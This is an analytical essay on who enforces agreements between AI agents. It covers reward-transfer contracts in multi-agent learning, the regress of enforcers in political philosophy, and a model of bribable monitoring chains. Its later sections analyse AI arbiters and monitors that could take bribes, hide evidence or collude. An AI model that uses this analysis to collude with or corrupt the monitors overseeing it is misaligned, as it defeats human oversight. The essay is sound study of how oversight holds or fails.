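# Who enforces the enforcer in agreements between AI agents

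## Contracts between AI agents and the enforcer they take for granted

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying goods, booking services, writing and running code, or bargaining with other programs. Agents that act for different owners can often gain from an agreement, such as a trade or a promise not to overuse a shared resource, but often each can also gain by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. Economists and political theorists have long studied this problem among people and states, and computer scientists who train groups of agents have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

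An agreement binds only if it has an enforcer, meaning someone or something that penalizes a party for breaking it. For a lease, the enforcer is a court, whose orders bailiffs carry out. For AI agents, it could also be a court, or it could be the operator of the platform on which they trade, code that holds a deposit, another AI agent, or the parties themselves, who can refuse to deal with each other again. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of research questions about cooperation among machines and people, lists reputation, a social planner, contracts and hardware as ways for agents to commit themselves, and notes that each depends on some social infrastructure.

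### The prisoner's dilemma

In a social dilemma, each party does what is best for itself, and the result is worse for all of them. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022). Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff.

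| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| First agent defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting brings an agent 0 instead of −1 if the other cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the other defects. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other agent does. Both agents defect and lose 2 each, though they would have lost only 1 each by cooperating. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two motives that can produce such a result, both present in this game: greed, the wish to exploit a cooperator (0 beats −1), and fear, the wish to avoid being exploited (−2 beats −3).

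Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only its own. The agents could promise each other beforehand to cooperate, but a promise wouldn't change the payoffs in the table.

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose the two agents play round after round, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now. Cooperating forever is worth −1 − δ − δ² − …, or −1/(1 − δ). Defecting today brings 0 now and −2 in every later round, which is worth −2δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting when δ is ½ or more.

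The agents must also be ones that would carry out the threat to defect for ever. Game theorists test this by checking whether the strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating alone at any point in the game, including after a breach. The threat passes this test because once both agents expect defection, neither can do better than defect.

An agreement is self-enforcing when each party keeps it because doing so is in its interest, given what the others will do. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) gives a strict version, in which the parties themselves judge whether a violation has occurred and the victim's only recourse is to end the agreement. In a binding agreement, an outside enforcer imposes the terms, whatever the parties later prefer. Agents that meet once, or that care little about later rounds, cannot count on self-enforcing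 agreements, and much of the research on contracts between artificial agents has started from binding ones.

### A contract written into the reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in one environment, each from its own reward. Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov game, in which the current state and everyone's actions determine the rewards and the next state. Agents that learn separately in a social dilemma tend to learn to defect.

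Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell add a bargaining stage before play begins. One agent proposes a formal contract, a rule that transfers reward between agents according to states and actions, and the others accept or reject it. The transfers sum to zero, so a contract only redistributes reward. If everyone accepts, each agent from then on receives its original reward plus or minus its transfer. If anyone refuses, the agents play the original game.

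In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract under which a defector pays 1.5 to a cooperator is enough:

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| First agent defects | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperation is now dominant, because it yields −1 rather than −1.5 if the other agent cooperates, and −1.5 rather than −2 if it defects. Any transfer above 1 would have the same effect. The transfer removes the greed because exploiting a cooperator is now worse than cooperating. It also removes the fear, since a cooperator who is exploited receives the money and ends up better off than if it had defected too.

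The paper's main theorem generalises the example to Markov games in which every agent observes the full state. With one proposer and a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the enlarged game maximises joint welfare, the sum of the agents' original rewards.

The proof rests on the proposer's incentives. The proposer can offer a forcing contract for the plan of action with the highest joint welfare, charging any agent that departs from the plan more than it could gain by departing. The contract can include a signing transfer, a payment between the agents on signature, set so that each of the others does no worse by accepting than by refusing. They accept, and the proposer keeps the remaining gain. If the agents had instead settled on an equilibrium with lower joint welfare, the proposer could switch to the forcing contract, offer the others slightly more than they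 had, and keep the rest of the improvement. Since the proposer would gain by switching, the original outcome could not have been an equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets −2 without the contract and −1 if both cooperate under it. The proposer can therefore charge the other agent 1 for signing. The other agent then gets −2, the same as without the contract, and the proposer gets 0. The proposer takes the entire gain in joint welfare, which rises from −4 to −2.

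That lopsided split also occurs when agents learn to use contracts. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, trained a Sender that sees a whole grid but cannot move in it, and a Receiver that moves but sees about a tenth of the grid. A contract gave the Sender a share of the Receiver's reward in return for advice. When both wanted the same objects, each averaged 53.72 per episode if advice was free. Once the Sender could charge for advice, it averaged 78.49 and the Receiver 6.31. The Receiver still had reason to sign, since it averaged −20.81 without advice.

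The guarantee also depends on there being only one proposer. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell give an example in which it fails with several. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation mechanisms for agents built on language models, cites a related older result by Jackson and Wilkie that side payments do not bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when each player commits to them on its own. A rich set of contracts also takes more work to define. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that an agent that sets transfers action by action must specify them for every joint action in every state.

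The experiments support the theory in small environments. The researchers tested contracts in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution management and a shared resource, and agents with contracts reached higher joint welfare than agents without. Exploring possible contracts during learning proved difficult, so the researchers devised a training method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, that borrows from techniques for agents with several objectives. The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), adds that a richer set of contracts raises welfare even when agents see only part of the state.

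### An agreement that nobody can break

An agent under a formal contract can defect, but it cannot avoid the resulting transfer, because the transfer is part of the reward it receives. The work of Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell therefore has no concept of "breaking" a contract; the contract only makes defection less rewarding. Christoffersen (2024), in *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, a master's-level treatment of the same framework, describes the agents as having "software infrastructure" that lets them precommit to changes in their incentives. That infrastructure is the enforcer. It reads the states and actions that the contract mentions, computes the transfer without error, charges no fee and has no payoff of its own.

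The enforcer is easier to see in earlier work by Hughes and colleagues, who used a three-player game called Gifting. Each player starts with five chips and on each turn must give one away or discard it. The players with the most chips at the end share a prize of 1. Two players who swap chips can beat the third, but each would rather receive a chip than give one. Ordinary learners discarded all their chips, and all three tied. In the first version of the remedy, when two agents offered identical contracts, the environment enforced them by blocking every action except the promised one. Two agents with access to contracts then reliably beat a third without it.

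The researchers called this "heavy-handed" and built a second version closer to contract law. An agent had six time steps to do what it had promised, and lost 1 point of reward if it did not. Agents could now breach a contract, but this version was harder to learn. Agents that still acted at random kept incurring the penalty and learned not to sign, so the researchers had to force contract offers during training. The agents did eventually form alliances, though they gave fewer chips than under the first version, probably because they did not always keep their contracts. Every breach still brought the penalty, and Hughes and colleagues left for future work how contracts might emerge and persist without imposed enforcement.

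More recent models keep the same arrangement. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026), agents make bilateral agreements on cutting methane, and an agent that falls short of its largest commitment loses a fixed amount of reward, whatever the size of the shortfall. The experimenter sets this penalty, and setting it to zero makes the agreements non-binding.

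Sreenivas and Larson explicitly assume enforcement, writing that it "is not an issue" in their setting because the literature generally treats it as a modelling abstraction. This assumption comes from economics. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, describes the standard model, in which an external enforcer compels payments between the parties. If *u* stands for the players' payoffs in the underlying game and *b* for the payments, the parties in effect play a new game with payoffs *u* + *b*. A formal contract between learning agents changes their rewards in the same way. But Watson adds in a footnote that "at some level all enforcement is self-enforcement", and that economists leave out the incentives of third parties for convenience.

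Assuming a reliable enforcer for convenience is reasonable when the question is whether agents can find good contracts and agree to them, since answering it doesn't require modeling a corrupt judge. The theorem then shows what agents could achieve if their contracts held, but it doesn't show how to enforce them.

### Who collects the 1.5

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that binding reward transfers alter agents' incentives directly, which may not be feasible in practice. Outside a training run, nobody can count on being able to edit the reward of someone else's agent. Deployed agents can instead exchange money, computing time or access to a service, but someone or something has to carry out the transfer. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), for instance, gives this task to a software gate run by a third party that both sides trust. In *Commitment To Cooperation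 With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), code or an AI judge applies the terms that language models negotiate. Research on cooperative agents often assumes a trusted central mediator without saying so, according to *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023).

The collector is whoever moves the 1.5. Even an honest collector can act only on what it can observe. Watson describes a case where a worker can put effort into one of three projects and the enforcer sees only a noisy signal of the choice. The best project would yield a joint value of 8. The worker would prefer it to the second project only if the bonus for a good signal were at least 40, but with any bonus above 22 the worker would rather choose the third project. No bonus can therefore get the worker to choose the best project, and the parties have to settle for a joint value of 6.

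The contract also needs a reliable collector. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected transfer must exceed 1 for cooperation to stay dominant, so with a fine of 1.5, the collector must catch and charge more than two defectors in three. Raising the fine lowers the required rate, provided that the defector can pay it and the collector is willing to take it.

Willingness is the harder matter, because a real collector has interests of its own. If it charges every defector the full 1.5 but keeps the money, exploiting a cooperator is still unprofitable, so greed gives no reason to defect. Fear does, however, because a cooperator who meets a defector ends at −3 again. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both Nash equilibria, and each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A collector that keeps less than a third of each fine leaves cooperation dominant, and could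 do so indefinitely without upsetting the agreement.

However, it would earn nothing that way if the contract works, because both agents would cooperate and no fine would fall due. It could instead charge for its services. Since the contract is worth 1 to each agent, it could charge the pair almost 2 in total and they would still be better off with the contract. It could also sell its decision about whether to collect a fine. After a breach, the defector would pay up to 1.5 to escape the fine, and the victim would pay up to 1.5 to have it collected. Or the collector could take more than the contract allows, from defectors and cooperators alike, since the power to debit an account for a breach is also a power to debit it without one. The formula inside a reward function limits the transfer to 1.5, but a person, company or agent with access to the accounts has no comparable limit.

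Economists have found this problem in auctions. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a seller who alone sees the bids can raise the price by inventing a bid just below the highest. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites Akbarpour and Li, who showed that many standard mechanisms become infeasible when a rational auctioneer can exploit its information in ways like this, unless some further device commits the auctioneer to the rules.

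A further device of that kind might be a regulator that fines a dishonest collector, a deposit that the collector forfeits, or customers who leave. Each penalizes the collector for cheating, as the collector was supposed to penalize the two agents. But each raises the same doubt about what would make the regulator, the holder of the deposit or the customers act when the time comes, which leaves open whether the collector needs a collector of its own.

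## The regress argument and the places where it can stop

The regress of enforcers is the argument that the collector needs a regulator, the regulator needs a supervisor, and so on without end. It has four premises:

1. An agreement that a party could gain by breaking needs an enforcer other than the parties.
2. An enforcer is a self-interested agent.
3. Such an agent does its task only if another enforcer would make neglecting it costly.
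4. Enforcers are finite in number.

By premises 1 to 3, the agreement needs an enforcer, that enforcer needs another, and so on. By premise 4, the supply of enforcers runs out, so the last one has nobody above it and no reason to do its task. The enforcer below it then faces no penalty for neglecting its own task, so it does the same, and the failure spreads down to the agreement itself.

Bribery can have this effect. A regulator could try to stop the collector from waiving the fine of 1.5 for a bribe of nearly that much by charging it 2 for every waiver. But if the regulator gains nothing by charging the collector, the collector can offer it 0.5 not to and still keep almost 1. An inspector above the regulator would want a share too. Each extra layer makes the shares smaller, but an official who doesn't risk punishment may accept very little.

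The four premises do not quite yield the conclusion. Three people can each have someone watching them if they watch each other in a circle, so the argument needs a fifth premise, which usually goes unstated:

5. Following the enforcers upwards never leads back to one already passed.

The five premises cannot all be true of an agreement that holds. Many rules do hold, if imperfectly, as the economist Leonid Hurwicz observed in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* In each of those cases, at least one premise must be false.

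### Testing the premises

The best-known defence of premise 1 is in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), where he writes that covenants "without the sword are merely words". Hobbes concedes that bees and ants live together without a ruler, but says their agreement is natural. He argues that people compete for honour, think themselves wiser than their rulers, and agree only by covenant, so they need a common power to make them keep it.

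The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample, since two sufficiently patient agents can keep each other cooperating. Hurwicz mentions similar evidence about people from Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner, who agree with Hobbes that enforcement is important but reject the need for an outside authority, because members of a group can enforce rules on one another. Hobbes's own premises may not always require an outside authority either. The philosopher Joshua Cohen, in *Getting past Hobbes*, reads him as holding that peaceful cooperation is rational for anyone who can count on it from others, but that people lack this assurance. So premise 1 is safest for strangers who meet once, and weaker for parties who will deal with each other again.

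Premise 2 claims that an enforcer is an agent and that it is self-interested. A locked gate is a counterexample to the first claim. Plato's *Republic* bears on the second. In it, Socrates says that the guardians of the ideal city must not get drunk, and Glaucon replies that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. The remark is about wine, but Hurwicz reads it as a general claim that rulers can be trusted without oversight.

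Plato himself was less trusting. Later in the dialogue, Socrates worries that the city's guardians could turn on the citizens, as hungry or badly trained sheepdogs might attack their flock like wolves. He says a good education would be the "chief safeguard" but declines to affirm that the guardians have had one. He also wants to test them from childhood for resistance to fear and pleasure. They are to own nothing beyond necessities, live in houses that anyone may enter, receive a fixed stipend and never handle gold or silver, because Socrates thinks that land and money of their own would make them the citizens' enemies and masters. Much of this programme removes what a guardian could gain by betraying the city, rather than improving the guardian's character, which would be unnecessary if Plato had thought character was enough.

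The classic text for premise 3 is Juvenal's *Satire 6*, a long Roman poem attacking wives. Friends advise a husband to lock his wife indoors under guard, and the speaker asks who will guard the guards, since the wife will start with them. In a longer version of the passage, which is of disputed authorship and comes from a manuscript found at Oxford in 1899, the guards accept sex in return for silence and cannot report her because they took part. The original worry was therefore that an enforcer would collude with the person it should watch, as these guards did when the wife offered them more than their employer did.

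Premise 3 is that only a further enforcer could keep a guard honest. Juvenal's case supports the weaker claim that an unsupervised guard can be bribed. A guard might stay honest for other reasons, such as wanting a promotion or disliking bribes.

Premise 4 is hard to dispute. Hurwicz writes that an infinity of guardians "is not usually available", and giving each guardian several clients helps only until the guardians reach capacity. Software guards are easy to copy, but every copy uses computing time, and identical copies might all accept the same bribe. But a finite group can have an open-ended series of later occasions to act, so game theorists can describe groups whose members punish those who fail to punish.

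### Hobbes's sovereign and its critics

Hobbes had lived through the English Civil War and wanted a government that would not collapse from within. In *Leviathan*, people agree with one another to give all their power to one man or assembly, the sovereign, who then enforces every other agreement. The sovereign makes no agreement with the subjects and so cannot break one. If there were such an agreement, and some subjects alleged a breach that others denied, no judge could decide between them. The dispute would return "to the sword again", defeating the purpose of having a sovereign.

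The regress appears in chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes lists opinions he thought fatal to a state. One is that the sovereign is subject to the civil law. Hobbes replies that putting the law above the sovereign also puts a judge above him, with power to punish him. That judge is a new sovereign, and by the same reasoning there must be a third sovereign to punish the second, "and so continually without end".

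The argument is a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* sets out. Suppose a higher authority decides whether the government has overstepped its limits. If the higher authority also has limits, people can accuse it of overstepping them, and someone must then judge that accusation. If it has no limits, it is the absolute sovereign, and the government below it was never sovereign. *Hobbesian Sovereignty and the Rights of Subjects* (Curran, 2019) gives the example of a king whom a parliament can check. On Hobbes's reasoning, the parliament is then the real sovereign. Hobbes did not think dividing the power would solve the problem, and he blamed the Civil War on the belief that King, Lords and Commons each held part of it.

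Hobbes concludes that the last enforcer must be unbound, meaning that nobody may judge or punish it. The law of nature obliges the sovereign to keep the people safe, but no human may enforce that duty. Hobbes does not promise that the sovereign will be good, but argues that the burdens of even the most oppressive government are slight compared with the miseries of civil war. He therefore has to reject premise 3 in the sovereign's case and hold that an enforcer with nobody above it would still keep the peace well enough to be worth having.

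John Locke, in the *Second Treatise on Government* (1690), doubted that an absolute monarch solves the problem. He argued that people need government because without it each is judge in his own case, and someone unjust enough to injure his brother will hardly condemn himself for it. But absolute monarchs "are but men", so a monarch who answers to nobody is also judge in his own case, and he commands a multitude. On this view, Hobbes's sovereign ends the regress but leaves the original problem with the person who can do the most harm.

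Cohen argues that Locke's point holds even on assumptions that Hobbes shared, because the risks of absolute authority outweigh its benefits. As an alternative, he describes a "normative order", in which everyone treats certain public norms as the final authority and the government is legitimate only while it complies with them. But people disagree about what norms require, and somebody has to decide, as Hobbes would point out.

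Other critics find the problem in *Leviathan* itself, where subjects may resist when their lives are in danger and owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. Jean Hampton remarked in *The failure of Hobbes's social contract argument*, a chapter of a 1986 book on Hobbes, that few readers come away from *Leviathan* as convinced absolutists. In a passage that Curran quotes, Hampton reads the whole of chapter 21 of *Leviathan* as explaining when subjects would be prudent to "renege on their contract creating the sovereign". Gregory Kavka, in a book of the same year, also concluded that the case for absolutism fails. Curran goes further and argues that Hobbes himself undermined it, because if obedience ends when protection does, subjects must judge for themselves whether protection has ended.

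That leaves the final judgment with the people whose quarrels the sovereign was meant to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may then never really have left the state of nature. John Bramhall, a bishop of Hobbes's time, called the book a "Rebell's Catechism". But the objection also shows that the sovereign's power depends on its subjects, which Hobbes's legal argument leaves in the background. As Hobbes himself says, the sovereign punishes with the subjects' combined strength. If enough of them stop lending it, the sovereign cannot punish anyone, even though no court may judge it.

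### Who may judge, and who has a reason to act

Hobbes's higher power is both "a Judge" and "a Power to punish". The first role raises a regress of authority, about who may judge whether an enforcer has done wrong, and the second raises a regress of incentives, about who has a reason to act if it has.

People can end a regress of authority by agreeing on a final decision-maker. A football match can continue after a wrong call because the players accept the referee's decision as final. The final say can also be divided among several bodies. *Leviathan* rules this out, but *Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* argues that a complex system such as that of the United States may escape Hobbes's dilemma if it is "determinately rule-governed". If the rules settle which body decides which question, every dispute has a final judge, though no judge has unlimited power.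 But the rules themselves have to come from somewhere. *Norberto Bobbio*, an essay on the Italian philosopher of law, describes the resulting puzzle: if politics is impossible without law and all law comes from politics, there seems to be either a vicious circle or an infinite regress.

Agreeing on a final judge does not fix the judge's incentives. Two AI agents can settle whose ruling counts by declaring in their contract that the collector's ruling on a breach is final. But this makes the ruling more valuable to anyone willing to bribe the collector, because the loser cannot appeal. Conversely, without an agreed judge, two guards who are both eager to punish a breach may disagree about whether one occurred, and each may then punish the other for punishing wrongly. *Locating Sovereignty* connects the two problems by remarking that the power to enforce must follow the authority to decide.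 A court may have that authority, but its rulings have no effect if no bailiff will carry them out.

At the other extreme, Telser's self-enforcing agreements have no judge except the parties. Hobbes feared such private judgment because it could lead to war. It is much less dangerous when the worst either party can do is walk away, and whether the agreement lasts then depends almost entirely on incentives.

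### Hurwicz's true game

Hurwicz shared the Nobel prize for mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with finding rules under which self-interested people produce a desired outcome. In his terms, a mechanism consists of the moves open to each player and a function that maps each combination of moves to an outcome. Adding the players' preferences over outcomes turns the mechanism into a game.

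Designers usually include only legal moves in a game, but Hurwicz adds the illegal ones because enforcement is needed only where people can break the rules. In what he calls the "true game", players choose from everything they could feasibly do, and the outcome function gives what would actually happen, including the consequences of breaking the law.

This is why he denies that Nash equilibria enforce themselves. The usual argument that they do is that no player can gain by being the only one to depart from an equilibrium, so there is nothing to enforce. This assumes that players consider only legal moves and that some mechanism delivers the outcomes the rules specify. Without enforcement, a player who can't gain by any legal move may still gain by breaking the rules.

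Under the contract in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium as long as defectors pay. Suppose each agent can also defect and move its money out of the collector's reach. Against a cooperator, this brings 0 instead of −1, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. If both agents do it, the outcome is the same as with no contract. To restore cooperation, someone must impose a penalty greater than 1 for evasion. In the simulations of Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, no agent could avoid the transfer, so the legal game and the true game were the same.

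For Hurwicz, enforcement succeeds when illegal strategies in the true game are less attractive than legal ones. A strict version would require that, for every illegal strategy, some legal one is better whatever the other players do. Hurwicz thinks this is too strict, since a normally law-abiding player may do badly by obeying when everyone else cheats. Implementation, a broader idea, succeeds when the true game's equilibrium outcomes match those the designer wanted, and it requires money and information as well as penalties.

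His denial applies only to equilibria of the legal game, so it does not rule out self-enforcing agreements. If the game already includes breach, evasion and bribery as moves, and still nobody gains by departing from the agreement, no profitable illegal move remains. The guardians must also be players in this larger game, able to take bribes themselves. The regress then becomes the question of whether the game has an equilibrium in which the guardians do their work.

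### Stopping without another guardian

Hurwicz thinks the regress often stops, and he describes several ways it might. He calls his evidence "casual empiricism", and most of it consists of single examples.

Some penalties need no guardian at the moment of punishment. Spikes at a car park slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Some tribes in what is now Washington State used to leave an offender on an island without a boat, too far from shore to swim. Hurwicz considers such devices perhaps the least important case. They still need people at an earlier stage, to install the spikes or row the offender out. A device removes the chance to bribe an official after the offence, but whoever sets it up can still be bribed.

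Hurwicz puts more weight on "intervenors", his term for people who both reject corruption on ethical grounds and have the power to discourage it in lower guardians. He believes that such people exist but are rare, and that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them. He reads Glaucon as assuming that all guardians are intervenors, and Juvenal as assuming that none are. One intervenor is enough to end the regress, if the people making the appointment can recognise one and want one.

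Elections can work even without intervenors. Suppose the police and their supervisors are corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. Voters suffer from the corruption and can remove the supervisors, who then have a reason to make the police behave. The voters are third-level guardians, and the police guard the voters, so the arrangement is a loop and breaks premise 5. Hurwicz assumes free voting and an "aroused public", which is a substantial assumption because a single vote rarely decides an election and each voter may leave it to others to find out about corruption.

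Ambition can have a similar effect. In one agency, officials took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs, as the regress argument predicts. The scheme ended when unelected higher judicial officials set up a sting operation and had the corrupt members arrested. Hurwicz thinks they acted from self-interest, because the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Contrary to premise 3, nobody needed to threaten them with a penalty for inaction, though their reward did depend on others being willing to promote them for exposing corruption. If the people taking bribes had controlled promotions, the same ambition would have kept the judicial officials quiet. Hurwicz grants that self-interest will not always produce honest conduct, and cites Prohibition in the United States as a law that was never effectively enforced.

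Hurwicz's last device is a circle of guards. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so three people are enough for every guard to be watched. Hurwicz says that the circle succeeds if watching "implies being successful in creating truthful behavior", a condition that assumes most of what a sceptic would want him to show.

Suppose instead that watching takes effort and that each guard does it only to avoid a penalty. If all three watch, each has a reason to continue. But if none of them watches, no one will catch a guard who neglects the job, so none has a reason to start. Both states are therefore stable, and the arrangement doesn't determine which one occurs. The guards could also agree to split the treasure three ways, with no one left to report them.

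Hurwicz adds that any guard in the circle can be an intervenor, and this would help with both problems. If guard 1 is honest and always watches guard 3, then guard 3 has a reason to watch guard 2, and guard 2 to watch guard 1. An honest guard would also refuse to share the treasure. Without an honest guard, the circle works only if the guards expect each other to be diligent and cannot make a deal.

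Each possible stopping place denies one of the five premises and brings a dependence of its own:

| Where the regress stops | Premise denied | What the arrangement then depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere: an endless chain | 4: enforcers are finite in number | An unlimited supply of enforcers, or of later occasions to punish |
| An unbound top | 3: an enforcer works only under another enforcer | A top enforcer that keeps order unsupervised, and subjects who go on obeying it |
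| An honest top | 2: an enforcer is self-interested | Finding honest enforcers and giving them enough power |
| A machine | 2: an enforcer is an agent | The people who build, supply and can alter the machine |
| A circle | 5: the chain never leads back to an enforcer already passed | Guards who expect diligence from each other and do not collude |
| The parties themselves | 1: the enforcer is someone other than the parties | Parties that can detect a breach and lose something by it later |

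## Layers of monitors and layers of AI arbiters

The regress argument assumes that the supply of enforcers runs out. The economist Bruno Strulovici, in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (2021), instead assumed an endless line of monitors and proved that the chain still fails unless the money for paying and fining them is also unlimited.

### Monitors who can sell their silence

The model begins with a suspect, M₀, who commits a crime or doesn't. The crime could be a breach of contract between AI agents. A first monitor, M₁, can investigate at a cost *c* or shirk and avoid the cost. If the suspect is guilty, an investigation uncovers the guilt with probability λ. M₁ then announces that it found the suspect guilty or that it found nothing, and it can accuse the suspect without proof.

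If M₁ reports nothing, the game ends. If M₁ makes an accusation, a second monitor, M₂, may investigate whether M₁ had proof, and may accuse M₁, truly or falsely. M₃ then checks M₂'s accusation, and so on. Each monitor is new, so no monitor checks someone who checks it. Strulovici prefers this to Hurwicz's circle of guards, where each guard has indirect influence over the one watching it.

A monitor Mₙ that accuses another monitor receives a reward Rₙ, and the accused monitor pays a fine Pₙ₋₁. But a monitor that has found proof can also offer to hide it for a payment.

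Whether the two strike a deal depends on what they would have between them. If Mₙ publishes its proof, it gains Rₙ. It also exposes itself to the next monitor, which may accuse it falsely. If that happens with probability αₙ₊₁, the expected fine is αₙ₊₁Pₙ. The accused loses Pₙ₋₁. If Mₙ hides the proof, the game ends and neither gains or loses anything apart from the bribe, which only moves money between them. Publication therefore survives bargaining only if

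Rₙ ≥ Pₙ₋₁ + αₙ₊₁Pₙ.

The reward must cover the fine that the accused would avoid plus the accuser's own expected fine. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the collector catches a defector liable for 1.5 and runs no risk of being falsely accused itself, it needs a reward of at least 1.5 to turn down every bribe the defector would pay. If there is a one in ten chance that a supervisor will falsely accuse the collector and fine it 2, the reward must be at least 1.7. With a smaller reward, the collector takes bribes to hide every real defection it finds, so any accusation it publishes must be false.

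### Why the rewards have to grow

A reward big enough to beat the bribe creates a new temptation, which is to accuse everybody. A blind accusation earns Rₙ and saves the cost of investigating. Two things can go wrong for the accuser. The next monitor may investigate honestly, with probability βₙ₊₁, and find the lie, with probability λ. Or the next monitor may accuse it regardless of the facts, with probability δₙ₊₁. Blind accusation stops being profitable only if

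Rₙ ≤ (λβₙ₊₁ + δₙ₊₁)Pₙ.

The bracketed term is the chance that a false accuser pays the fine. Investigations sometimes miss the truth, so this chance is below 1 whenever the next monitor might investigate honestly. The fine Pₙ must therefore be larger than the reward Rₙ. The no-collusion condition, applied one level up, requires the next reward Rₙ₊₁ to be at least Pₙ, so each reward must be larger than the last.

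The minimum rate of growth depends on how large the bracket can be. Since βₙ₊₁ and δₙ₊₁ add up to at most 1, the bracket is largest when the next monitor seldom investigates and otherwise accuses blindly. It can't investigate too seldom, however. What Mₙ gains from an honest investigation is mainly protection against exposure, which is worth at most βₙ₊₁Pₙ, and this has to cover the cost *c*. If no reward may exceed a cap *R*, then Pₙ can't exceed *R* either, and βₙ₊₁ must be at least *c*/*R*. Putting that minimum into the bracket gives the smallest factor by which rewards must grow at each level:

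G = 1 / (λ*c*/*R* + 1 − *c*/*R*).

Suppose an investigation costs 1, the cap is 100, and an investigation succeeds half the time. Then G = 1/(0.005 + 0.99), or about 1.005. A reward that starts at 1 grows by about half a percent per level and passes the cap after 919 levels.

At that point no permitted reward is high enough to do both jobs, and the monitor's announcement carries no information about the monitor below. The lower monitor then has no reason to investigate, because honest and false accusations get the same response. The same reasoning applies to each monitor below it, so honesty breaks down all the way to M₁.

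Better detection or a richer paymaster puts the problem off without removing it:

| Chance that an investigation succeeds (λ) | Cap on rewards (*R*) | Minimum growth per level | Levels before the reward passes the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.5% | 919 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.1% | about 4,600 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01% | about 46,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.005% | about 184,000 |

The problem may be less remote than these long chains make it look, because the figures are minimums and come from an odd case in which monitors accuse blindly almost all the time. Accusing everybody punishes every liar, so it deters lying more than a diligent monitor that misses half the lies. If every monitor investigated and reported honestly, the bracket would equal λ, so with λ at 0.5 the rewards would have to double at each level. Starting from 1, they would pass 100 in seven steps.

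The monitors in the model look ahead, so even a small chance of reaching the level where incentives fail is enough to make incentives fail at the lowest level too. The chance is small because the game continues only while each monitor accuses the one before.

### What the theorem needs

The result requires that monitors have no ethical motives and value money in the same way whatever else happens to them, that neighbours in the chain can strike deals, and that λ is below 1. With perfect detection, G equals 1 and rewards need not grow. Strulovici uses one monitor per level. Several monitors might find it harder to collude, but they would have to jointly decide what they had found.

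In the basic model, nobody checks a monitor that reports nothing, so silence is very safe. Strulovici sketches a version in which the next monitor may also punish shirking or hidden evidence. Even then, honest monitoring is impossible with limited funds if the chances of detecting a false accusation and of detecting improper silence add up to less than 1. If each is 0.5, as in the example, they add up to exactly 1 and the proof no longer applies, so honest monitoring might work, though that isn't proven. Software may help because a log can record whether an AI arbiter opened the evidence, even if it can't record whether the arbiter weighed it fairly.

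In a hierarchy with a fixed number of levels, the original regress argument applies whatever the budget, so the top monitor must have some reason to stay honest other than being monitored.

One such reason is character. *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici, 2020) gives the example of two laboratories that test an athlete's blood for a banned substance, one after the other, each using up one of the only two samples. Nobody can contradict the second laboratory, so if it is selfish, it will report whatever suits it. The first can then do the same, because there is no reliable result to compare with its own. But if everyone believes that the second laboratory is honest, an employer can punish the first for any discrepancy, and even a selfish first laboratory will test the blood properly. An honest second laboratory that nobody trusts has no such effect, so an ethical enforcer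 at the top disciplines the levels below only if they expect it to be ethical.

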